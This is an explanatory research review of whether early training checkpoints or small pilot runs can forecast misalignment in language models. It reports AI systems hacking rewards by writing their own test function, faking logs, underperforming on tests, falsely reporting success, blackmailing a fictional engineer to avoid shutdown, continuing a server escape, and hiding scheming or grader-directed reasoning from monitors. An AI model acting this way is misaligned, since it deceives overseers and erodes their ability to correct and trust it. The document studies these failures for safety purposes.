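They also built an agent that uses training logs to find when reward hacking began, without access to the clean score. It compares early answers with late ones, since a single answer from the middle of a run may look unremarkable. Simpler monitors that judged each sampled step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The agent works in retrospect, so it does not forecast hacking.

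### Misalignment that arrives after the task is learned

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow set of bad data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model's answers to unrelated questions then included wishes to harm people or take over the world.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied when this happens. They fine-tuned two copies of each of 12 open models for about 40 steps, one on insecure code and the other on secure code. They report saving a checkpoint every five steps, but the steps they list as safe for these runs are all multiples of four, so the actual spacing may have differed. Each checkpoint completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned if the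 copy trained on insecure code scored significantly lower than the copy trained on secure code.

With two random seeds for nearly every model, there were 23 comparisons, and seven ended in misalignment. In those seven, the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared came between step 8 and step 36. By then the models had learned an average of 93% of the task, which was to write insecure code. Stopping there would have avoided the misalignment, and the model would still have learned at least 90% of the task in five of the seven cases, and 75% and 87% in the other two. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 with one seed and all of it with the other, while its alignment was still about normal. By the end, its alignment score was 3 to 4 points below its counterpart's.

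All seven runs still looked safe at step 8, which is good news for anyone who wants to stop early, but a forecast that nothing would change would have been wrong for all of them. A forecast based on model size would have done better. Predicting misalignment for every model with more than 200 billion parameters, and no others, is right in 20 of the 23 comparisons, while predicting that no model becomes misaligned is right in 16. The size rule comes from the same 23 results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new models.

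"Safe" here means only that the difference was not statistically significant on ordinary prompts. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave two of the early-stopped models instructions that encouraged bad behaviour. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B then gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, close to the fully trained copy's 52–53% and well above the 21–27% of the copy trained on secure code. When told to be evil, DeepSeek-V3.1's early checkpoint gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, nearer to the secure copy's 36% than to the fully trained copy's 74%. Testing the early checkpoints with such instructions would therefore have helped to forecast Qwen's misalignment where ordinary prompts did not, but would not clearly have helped with DeepSeek's.

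Training on reckless medical advice gave the opposite result. All 12 models became misaligned. In 11 of them the last safe checkpoint came between steps 1 and 4, and the twelfth had no safe checkpoint. A forecast made at step 8 would therefore have been right for the medical models but wrong for those trained on code. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that bad medical advice is so close to the harmful behaviour in their test that a model learns both together. Early stopping could not have kept any of the medical models safe without losing more than a tenth of what they were learning. Misalignment that appears early enough for a checkpoint to reveal it may already be too closely tied to the task to avoid.

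### Signals that might come first

A measurement that changes before the behaviour does would be more useful to a developer. Arnold and Lörch reported in 2025 that the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, peaks before a model's behaviour changes during this kind of fine-tuning. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the same study found that alignment accounts for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour and is the last part to degrade. A developer can't tell from such a peak, or from a change in the LLC, what the network will do afterwards, and would also need to know how often the peak occurs in harmless runs.

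Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, propose hallucination, or making up facts, as an early behavioural sign of misalignment. In slides for a workshop at ICLR, a machine learning conference, they describe fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters on medical or mathematical data that was sound, mildly bad or strongly bad, and testing it every two steps. On bad medical data, the model began to make up facts from about step 2 and to give malicious answers at steps 14 to 16.

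The researchers put the warning time at 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. The two onsets they report are only 12 to 14 steps apart, so they must have measured the warning time differently. With either figure, malicious answers appeared after 3–4% of training, early enough that an ordinary test of an early checkpoint would have found them directly. On bad mathematical data, hallucination scores passed 60 out of 100 while malice stayed close to zero, so hallucination was a false alarm there. The researchers tested only one model and did not try stopping or correcting a run when the signal appeared.

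The order may not hold generally either. On medical data, Schreiber and Goldstein found lower alignment and lower truthfulness in seven models. Alignment began to fall first in five of them, and in the other two the checkpoints don't show which fell first. Their truthfulness test checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, which is different from inventing facts, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer could not assume that every kind of dishonesty appears before malice.

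### What developers have found in snapshots

The researchers in these experiments knew that the training data or the judge was bad, but developers of large commercial models usually don't know in advance what will go wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests of Opus 4 snapshots throughout fine-tuning. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception and sabotage, examined one early snapshot and advised against deploying it, even within Anthropic.

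| Behaviour | Early snapshots | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Goals the model stated when testers tried to draw them out | Anything from silly to malicious, varying between conversations | Mostly harmless, such as being a helpful assistant |
| Obeying instructions to deceive users, for example to sell sham medical products | In almost every case | At the much lower rate of earlier Claude models |
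| Acting as if fictional scenarios from a research paper were real | Sometimes | Largely gone |
| Carrying on with an escape from the company's servers that it was told had already begun | Present | Still largely present |
| Deception in Apollo Research's tests | More than in any leading model Apollo had studied | Not tested again |

While investigating the harmful obedience, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts (system prompts are instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts). Restoring the dataset was not enough, and the company also had to make several other changes to its methods. Anthropic attributes most of Apollo's findings to the same weakness. The fictional scenarios came from about 150,000 published research transcripts that had ended up in the pretraining data, and a small targeted dataset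 mostly removed their effect.

The escape attempts are closer to a fair test of a forecast. Ordinary training hardly penalized them, and Anthropic added specific countermeasures only very late, so the early behaviour mostly persisted. Similarly, the mouse kept going to the corner when its training never penalized that habit.

The snapshot tests also shaped later training. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training. In these assessments, models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake. They now think the main cause was that the safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and included very little in which the model used tools and acted on its own. In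 these unfamiliar situations, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. The researchers have since added tools and more varied instructions to the training.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026) examined o3's written reasoning at several points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model increasingly reasoned about how its answers would be graded or monitored. In alignment tests, the share of cases in which it remarked that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the increase, because in at least one scenario references to oversight multiplied while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. More recent models have shown the same growth.

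What happened next depended on the scenario. These figures compare a checkpoint late in that phase of reinforcement learning with the released model.

| Scenario | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log to avoid penalties | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on a test to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Reporting success on an impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | No figure given |

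A forecast of no change would have been right for the reasoning in the coding task, too high for the log scenario, and too low for the third case. The researchers don't yet know whether the fall in the log scenario means that the model improved or that it stopped putting this reasoning into words.

During training, the model also came to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be grading it, which the researchers noticed only through extensive manual review. A monitor built from the wording of an early checkpoint could therefore miss the same tendency later.

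### When a finding leads to a fix

A forecast from a checkpoint assumes that training goes on as planned. If the developer changes the data in response to a bad result, no one can tell from the final model whether the forecast was right. The harmful obedience in early Opus 4 snapshots might have lasted without the changes, or later training might have removed it anyway. To find out, Anthropic would have had to continue a second copy of the run without the changes, which would be expensive for a model of that size. When developers intervene this way, few cases remain for testing how reliably snapshot findings predict the final model.

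A developer who keeps changing the training until a test comes out clean may also end up with a model that passes the test but still has the tendency. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each fix removes the tendency 50% of the time, leaves it visible 20% of the time, and hides it from the test 30% of the time. If the developer tries again whenever the tendency is still visible, the process ends with a hidden tendency in 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%, of cases. The clean result would then be weak evidence that the tendency is gone, even though each fix was a reasonable response to the one before.

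Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios similar to their misconduct tests, including the one about blackmail. Showing the model good behaviour lowered its average rate of misconduct on those tests from 22% to 15%, and adding explanations of the values behind the behaviour lowered it to about 3%. But this kind of training did not reduce misalignment on other tests that the researchers had held back. They call this kind of fix risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

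They got better results from a much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It lowered misconduct on the original tests by about as much and did better on an older set of alignment tests that the training data did not resemble. This suggests that fixing a problem found in a snapshot need not amount to training for the test, provided that the fix uses different situations and the developer keeps some tests in reserve. Apollo's tests of the early Opus 4 snapshot could have served as a reserve, but Anthropic had no results from them for the final model and relied on similar scenarios of its own.

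### A tendency that shows only in the middle of training

Developers might want to examine earlier checkpoints even if they plan to test the final model thoroughly. Apollo Research argued in July 2026 that outside experts should routinely inspect training runs as well as finished models. Its concern is scheming, in which an AI pursues goals its developers don't want while hiding its intentions or abilities from them. A finished model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when oversight was really absent and if nobody could follow its reasoning.

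In the scenario Apollo finds most plausible, a model picks up a misaligned goal during long reinforcement learning. In some training tasks, pursuing the goal openly would reduce its reward, so it complies instead. At first this takes explicit reasoning, which the developers can read. This evidence then fades for several reasons.

- Training penalizes the occasions on which the model misjudges oversight and gets caught, so it becomes more cautious.
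- Developers often penalize long reasoning, and a model has no need to spell out a strategy that has become routine.
- Training for a helpful and harmless manner can soften the wording of the reasoning, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself.
- Developers who come across alarming reasoning may train the model on more acceptable examples.

Apollo presents this only as a possibility. It estimates a little over a 50% chance that scheming would be detectable during training and much harder to detect afterwards. The growth in reasoning about graders, which it says Anthropic has also reported for Claude Fable 5, supports the idea that such reasoning is readable at first. The evidence that it later fades is weaker. Apollo notes that GPT-5.6 remarks less often than GPT-5.5 that it is being tested, perhaps because the tests have become too obvious to mention. But these are different models, and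 GPT-5.6 may simply reason about testing less. Apollo also has an interest in the conclusion because it plans to carry out such inspections.

One objection to inspecting earlier checkpoints is that only the released model can do harm. Apollo accepts this for behaviour that is easy to bring out in the final model, such as the use of slurs, because a test can confirm that the behaviour has gone. It also concedes that such inspections would be unnecessary if interpretability tools became reliable enough to detect a scheming model directly.

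A tendency that appears and then vanishes is harder to interpret. The early Opus 4 snapshots often role-played characters with undesirable goals, but Anthropic found no coherent hidden goal in any snapshot. Wen and colleagues saw OLMo3 repeatedly adopt and drop shallow patterns during pretraining. Such a tendency may therefore be a passing phase, a problem that training has solved, or a problem that training has hidden. OpenAI could not tell the last two apart in its own model.

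Apollo proposes that inspectors also examine the training data and the developer's record of what it changed and why. If two neighbouring checkpoints behaved very differently, inspectors could concentrate on the data used between them. Apollo reports that developers' employees tend to attribute such problems to a few bad datasets or faulty graders. The dataset omitted from Opus 4's training fits that view, although restoring it did not solve the whole problem. The developer's record would also show which snapshot findings had led to a fix, so that inspectors could test forecasts on the findings that had been left alone.

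### Goals first or awareness first

Evan Hubinger and others have argued that the order in which a model acquires its goals and its situational awareness matters. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is an AI in training and of how its developers assess it. If early training gives a model a rough proxy, further training might gradually turn it into the intended goal. But if the model becomes situationally aware while it still has the proxy, it may behave well to keep training from changing its goal. Training would then have no bad behaviour to correct, so the proxy would remain. A model that becomes aware only after it has acquired the intended goal has no reason to resist training.

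On this account, the model would follow its proxy openly until it becomes aware, and later tests of its behaviour would be misleading. A checkpoint from before that point would therefore be a better guide to the final goal. But if the model becomes aware before it has any stable goal, no checkpoint could serve this purpose.

The available evidence suggests that models develop some awareness of oversight and training early. In o3, reasoning about oversight increased before safety training began. Early Opus 4 snapshots had already absorbed ideas about how Anthropic trains its models from their pretraining data, and some of these ideas were fictional. There is much less evidence of the stable misaligned goal that the argument also requires. Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for a misaligned persona in o3 and found none.

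The argument also assumes that a model learns the intended goal late, as the mouse learned to go for the cheese. A language model has read a great deal about what people want before fine-tuning begins, so it may be able to adopt the intended goal as early as any proxy. Kutasov and colleagues tried to make this more likely by training a model on documents about the character they wanted it to have and on stories about well-behaved AIs. With a large enough set of these, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement in alignment from this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning. They measured behaviour, not goals, but the result suggests that what a model learns before reinforcement learning can still influence it afterwards.

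## Can an early checkpoint replace a separate pilot run?

Anthropic and OpenAI tested snapshots from training runs that were already under way. A developer who hasn't started the full run can do a pilot run instead, but it gives different information than a snapshot does.

| | Early checkpoint of the full run | Smaller pilot run |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Same | Smaller |
| Random seed and order of the data | Same | Different |
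| Learning-rate schedule | Same, but barely begun | Complete |
| Late phases of training | Not reached | Reached, if small models have them |
| Number of tries | One | Several |
| Available before the full run starts | No | Yes |

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a mid-run checkpoint differs from a finished model trained on less data. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) wanted to measure how disagreement between copies of a model changes with training. They trained their own models because they judged that public models with only mid-schedule checkpoints wouldn't give reliable measurements.

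Which method works better depends on what makes the outcome hard to predict. If identical settings lead to different outcomes by chance, a checkpoint is better because it comes from the run being predicted. If every run drops its early proxy late in training, as the mouse in the corner maze did, the checkpoint gives the wrong prediction and a finished pilot would give the right one, provided the pilot behaves like the full model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code mainly misaligned models with more than 200 billion parameters, so a small pilot would probably have looked safe.

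### Branching from a checkpoint

Researchers can test how much of a run's outcome a checkpoint already determines. They copy the checkpoint, continue training each copy with the data in a different random order, and compare the finished models. If the models end up alike, the outcome no longer depended on chance by that checkpoint.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, introduced this test for image classifiers. They compared two finished copies, with parameters W₁ and W₂, by mixing them:

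W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

As α goes from 0 to 1, W(α) moves in a straight line from one copy to the other. The researchers measured the error rate of 30 mixtures along this line. The barrier is the highest error rate on the line minus the average of the two copies' error rates. The researchers called two copies linearly connected if the barrier was below two percentage points. A barrier that low suggests that both copies are in the same valley, or basin, of the loss.

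Copies that split at the very start of training were not connected, except in a small network for handwritten digits. In the other networks, mixtures halfway between two copies did no better than guessing. Copies that split later were connected. The split had to come after at least 3% and 1.5% of training for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, and after at least 20% and 16% for two larger networks trained on ImageNet. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with full-length training after the split, and the barriers hardly changed.

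Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all randomness from training. Both copies saw the same data in the same order and differed only by a change to one copy's parameters. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier. After 0.5% of training, the same small changes had much less effect, and by the halfway point, only very large changes still produced a barrier.

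Linear connection between two copies of a classifier doesn't establish that the choice between a shortcut and a core feature is settled after a few percent of training. Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that two copies classified differently, and for ordinary networks this number stayed about the same whether the copies split early or late. Two models in the same basin can therefore still disagree on particular inputs. To forecast a proxy, it would be better to compare the copies on inputs where the shortcut and the core feature point to different labels.

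Language models show a more gradual pattern. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small transformers to predict text one character at a time and split copies off at various points. The longer the copies had trained together before the split, the less their predictions disagreed. The disagreement followed a power law, a smooth curve with no obvious point at which the outcome becomes fixed. However, their measure averages over ordinary text, so it provides little information about rare inputs on which a proxy and the intended goal conflict.

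Stability in one stage of training may not carry over to the next. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining was the least stable during fine-tuning. Longer pretraining also reduced stability when they fine-tuned OLMo on mathematics problems. Even if a branching test shows that the outcome of pretraining is settled, a developer would have to repeat the test for fine-tuning.

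### Same settings, different heuristics

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using the same dataset and changing only the random seed. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", which use the same words in a different order and where the first doesn't imply the second.

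*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) examined the same 100 models and found that they fell into two basins. The 12 models in the smaller basin largely treated sentences as unordered sets of words, while the other 88 made more use of sentence structure. Both groups mostly followed the word-overlap shortcut. On sentence pairs where it gives the wrong answer, the smaller group averaged 9.6% accuracy and the larger group 30.1%. Since there are only two possible answers, these figures correspond to reliance scores of about +0.81 and +0.40.

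If a developer's full run is one of the 12, a single pilot with another seed has only a 12% chance of landing in the same basin. With five pilots, the chance that at least one lands there is 47%, and reaching 90% takes about 18. Even then, the developer would learn only that the outcome is possible, whereas a checkpoint of the full run could show which basin that particular model was heading for.

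To see whether models change basins, Juneja and colleagues followed 100 other BERT models at three points during fine-tuning on duplicate-question detection. These models also formed two groups. Models near the boundary tended to drift towards the larger group, while those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. The researchers conclude that it should be possible to detect early which heuristic a model will follow.

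That conclusion needs some caution, partly because the paper doesn't report how often an early forecast would have been right. The two groups' average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) on the distinguishing questions also differed very little, at 0.436 and 0.424. So the best evidence that basins trap models comes from a task where the basin hardly affected the behaviour being tested. RoBERTa, a model like BERT with longer pretraining, did not form clear groups. Training BERT's new output layer before the rest of the network also greatly reduced the barriers.

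The method is attractive for a developer who doesn't know the proxy because it needs no distinguishing inputs. Juneja and colleagues could predict how far a model relied on word overlap from barriers in the training loss alone. However, the method requires a collection of other finished models to compare with, and mixing parameters works only between models of the same size and design. A developer could do this for fine-tuning, where full-size pilots are affordable, but hardly for pretraining.

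### Path dependence

Training is path-dependent if chance events along the way, such as the starting weights or the order of the data, affect what the finished model does. Let R be the reliance score of the finished model. Its variance across runs with the same settings splits into two parts:

Var(R) = Var(E[R | θₜ]) + E[Var(R | θₜ)]

The first part is the variation that the checkpoint θₜ accounts for, and the second is the variation that remains among copies branched from the same checkpoint. If the second part is close to zero, the outcome is fixed by step t.

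Suppose half of all runs end with the proxy, and nine in ten copies branched from any one checkpoint end the same way. With the outcome scored as 0 or 1, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance among copies from the same checkpoint is 0.09. The checkpoint accounts for the other 0.16, or 64% of the variation. A pilot with another seed can't supply that information, but it can help estimate the 50% starting rate.

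A run's outcome can also be settled before it shows in the model's behaviour. In almost every run of the mouse experiment, the mouse switched during training from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese. Copies branched from an early checkpoint would therefore all have ended with the same goal, but behaviour at that checkpoint would have suggested the wrong one. Branching can show whether the outcome depends on chance, but at least one copy has to be trained to the end to find out what the outcome is.

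Branching therefore takes a lot of compute, since continuing three copies from the 10% mark uses as much as 2.7 full runs. Most developers could do this only with small models, and Frankle and colleagues' results suggest that the same percentage may not apply to larger ones.

Variation between seeds may change with model size. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Correcting for the limited size of the test set, which caused much of the smaller model's variation, gave estimates of 0.21 and 2.08. A developer who tried several seeds of only the small model would have seriously underestimated how much the large one could vary.

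Pretraining seems to follow the opposite pattern. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between separately trained language models falls as the models get larger, by roughly 17–37% for each tenfold increase in size across several model families. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns accuracy after fine-tuning and the other next-token predictions. But they mean a developer can't apply one standard correction to the seed variation in a small pilot.

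### Forecasting reward hacking from smaller runs

The best evidence in favour of pilots comes from research on reward hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two sizes of the Qwen3 language model by reinforcement learning on programming problems. They did 325 runs using 33 recipes, each a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and settings such as the learning rate.

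Deng and colleagues left a known loophole in the grading. In most runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution. The model could write its own version of this function to make any solution pass. In the other runs, it could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's sampled answers exploit the loophole.

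A model's hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. A model with a higher initial rate could take much longer to reach 50% hacking, and the same starting model could reach it early or late depending on the recipe. Generating more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to find the hack by chance. Putting easy problems first also tended to make it earlier. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few correct answers compete with the hack.

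SimHack is a program that simulates this process without training a language model. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model's answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each step it draws a batch of simulated answers and updates the probabilities. In simplified form,

new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies on a problem, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so hacking on one problem can make hacking on others more likely. The actual program applies the update to log-odds rather than probabilities.

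Deng and colleagues fitted the program to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under a single recipe. They then used it to forecast hacking in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each recipe. As a baseline, they repeatedly split the ten real runs in half and used the median onset in one half to predict the median onset in the other.

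| | SimHack | Five real runs of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

Simulations based on a smaller model can predict onset better than real runs of the target because onset varies so much by chance. Two sets of five runs with the same recipe differed by an average of 23.5% in their median onset. SimHack, by contrast, can pool information from every step of its ten small runs and average over 100 simulations. A developer with only one full run faces even more uncertainty than the five-run baseline suggests.

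The averages slightly understate both methods' errors because one recipe, with a lower learning rate, has an error of exactly zero for both. The researchers count runs that never reach 50% as having their onset at the last step, so probably none of this recipe's runs reached 50%. Without that recipe, the errors are 12.9% and 26.9%. SimHack did better on six of the remaining seven recipes.

Ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for a single run of the larger model, so the method saves compute only for developers who compare several recipes. The 133 GPU-hours don't include the sampling used to set the starting probabilities. Before training, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems from the larger model. This is about 20 times as many answers as an average training run of that model generates, although sampling an answer takes less compute than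 training on it.

This sampling also means that SimHack is only partly a pilot method. It combines the dynamics of small finished runs with a measurement of the target model at step zero, which is in effect the earliest possible checkpoint. The researchers used no later checkpoint of the target, so the experiment doesn't show whether SimHack would do better than testing the full run after, say, 5% of training.

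The forecasts were useful for choosing between recipes. Deng and colleagues picked four problem orderings that looked promising in simulation and tested them in real training. With these orderings, hacking began on average 96.6% later than with four simpler ones.

The evidence is limited because all the runs use programming problems, models from one family, and two loopholes the researchers already knew about. The main test covers only one of the loopholes, and the target recipes draw on the same set of problems as the small runs. SimHack also needs a detector that labels each answer as a hack or not, so it can forecast when a proxy will take over only if that proxy is already known.

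### How much is a reading worth?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a developer might use a checkpoint. Suppose that, before any test, there is a 50% chance that the finished model will follow a certain proxy. If it will, an early checkpoint already follows the proxy 90% of the time. If it won't, the checkpoint still follows the proxy 40% of the time, because many early shortcuts disappear later. Bayes' rule gives

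P(final proxy | positive reading) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

P(final proxy | negative reading) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

A negative reading from an early checkpoint changes the estimate more than a positive one, because false negatives are rare but false positives are common.

Whether to act also depends on the costs. A false alarm costs one needless variation, such as moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels. A miss costs whatever harm the finished model does, or the price of training it again. If the variation reliably removes the proxy, it is worth making whenever

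P × (cost of a miss) > (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

Intervening is worthwhile after a positive reading if a miss is more than 0.44 times as bad as a false alarm, and after a negative reading if a miss is more than six times as bad. The reading affects the decision only when the ratio is between 0.44 and six. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position takes almost no effort, so a developer should vary it whatever the checkpoint shows.

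Checkpoints are more useful when there are too many cues to vary them all. Suppose there are 20 candidates, each with a 5% chance of being the final proxy, and the test is as accurate as before. On average, eight or nine cues will test positive. Each of those then has about an 11% chance of being the final proxy, and each of the others has less than a 1% chance. The developer can concentrate on fewer than half of the cues, and any given final proxy has a 90% chance of being among them.

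A pilot can be combined with the checkpoint in the same way. Suppose the pilot follows the proxy 80% of the time when the full model will and 20% of the time when it won't. With the original 50% starting estimate, the chance of the final proxy becomes:

| | Pilot follows the proxy | Pilot does not |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint follows the proxy | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Checkpoint does not | 0.40 | 0.04 |

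These figures assume that the two tests err independently, which might not be true. Both tests would miss a proxy that appears only late in training and only in large models, so the true chance in the bottom right-hand corner could be higher than 4%.

### Restart or continue?

If a checkpoint follows a proxy and the developer decides to change the training data, the run can continue from that checkpoint or start again. Starting again uses an extra 5% of the run's compute if the checkpoint comes 5% of the way through, compared with 60% if it comes 60% of the way through. Testing early therefore makes it more practical to start again.

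The case for restarting is that early values can persist. Brown and Young trained agents on two goals in turn, and the agents kept some preference for the first. Achille and colleagues similarly found that networks trained too long on blurred images never fully recovered their accuracy. In Juneja and colleagues' work, models near the centre of a basin became harder to dislodge as training went on.

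None of these experiments tests whether a developer should continue or restart a run after correcting the data, though. Brown and Young's second stage mostly left the old preference unpenalized, whereas a developer who adds distinguishing inputs penalizes the proxy. Juneja and colleagues did not change the data. Researchers would need to correct the data, continue some runs, restart others, and compare how much the two groups rely on the proxy at the end.

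Restarting also has a drawback. Because early training is so sensitive to tiny changes, the new run may differ from the old one in ways unrelated to the correction. It could adopt another proxy, so the developer would have to test it from the beginning.

As a middle course, a developer who has saved many checkpoints can return to the last one before the proxy's onset and continue training from there with corrected data. This should leave less to undo, but it assumes that the proxy had not begun to form before it showed in the model's behaviour. In the network that learned modular addition, the new algorithm was forming for thousands of epochs before test performance improved.

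If the budget allows, the developer can also keep training an uncorrected copy for a while. If both the corrected and uncorrected copies drop the proxy, the early reading was a false alarm. Anthropic lacked this comparison for its early Opus 4 snapshots.

### A combined procedure, and how to test it

For a developer who can afford small pilots but only one full run, the evidence suggests the following order of work.

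1. Train several small pilots to the end with different seeds, and test them on as many candidate cues as possible. Record which proxies appear, when they appear, and whether they last.
2. Branch a few of these pilots at different points to find out how long the outcome depends on chance.
3. Correct the cheap problems before the full run starts. Varying a cue that turns out not to matter usually costs little.
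4. During the full run, test a series of checkpoints on the same cues, starting once the model is skilled enough to have a measurable goal. Investigate any cue on which the full model and the pilots differ.
5. If a proxy appears, compare a corrected copy with an unchanged one for a short time before deciding whether to restart.
6. Test the finished model regardless of the earlier results.

The first three steps come before the full run, so the checkpoint tests can't replace them. The pilots also can't replace the fourth step when different seeds lead to different proxies.

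Nobody seems to have measured how well such a procedure works. A proper study would use many full runs in tasks with known proxies, including some where the early proxy lasts and some where it disappears. Researchers would record forecasts at set points, such as 1%, 5% and 20% of training, and then leave the runs alone. They would compare forecasts from checkpoints, from pilots and from both, using the same total compute for each. Each method would also have to predict better than two simple rules, that the current proxy will persist and that the model will end up using the most available cue.

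The study would need to be fairly large. If the true false-alarm rate is 40%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes about 90 runs that don't end with the proxy. If half of all runs do end with it, the total is about 180. At 49 GPU-hours each, these runs would use close to the 9,000 GPU-hours that Deng and colleagues used for their dataset.

That dataset could be used for a first test without new training. It records the model's answers at every step, and the researchers plan to release it. Others could then check whether the first 10 or 20 steps of a target run predict the onset of hacking better than SimHack does, and whether adding those steps to the simulator improves its forecasts.
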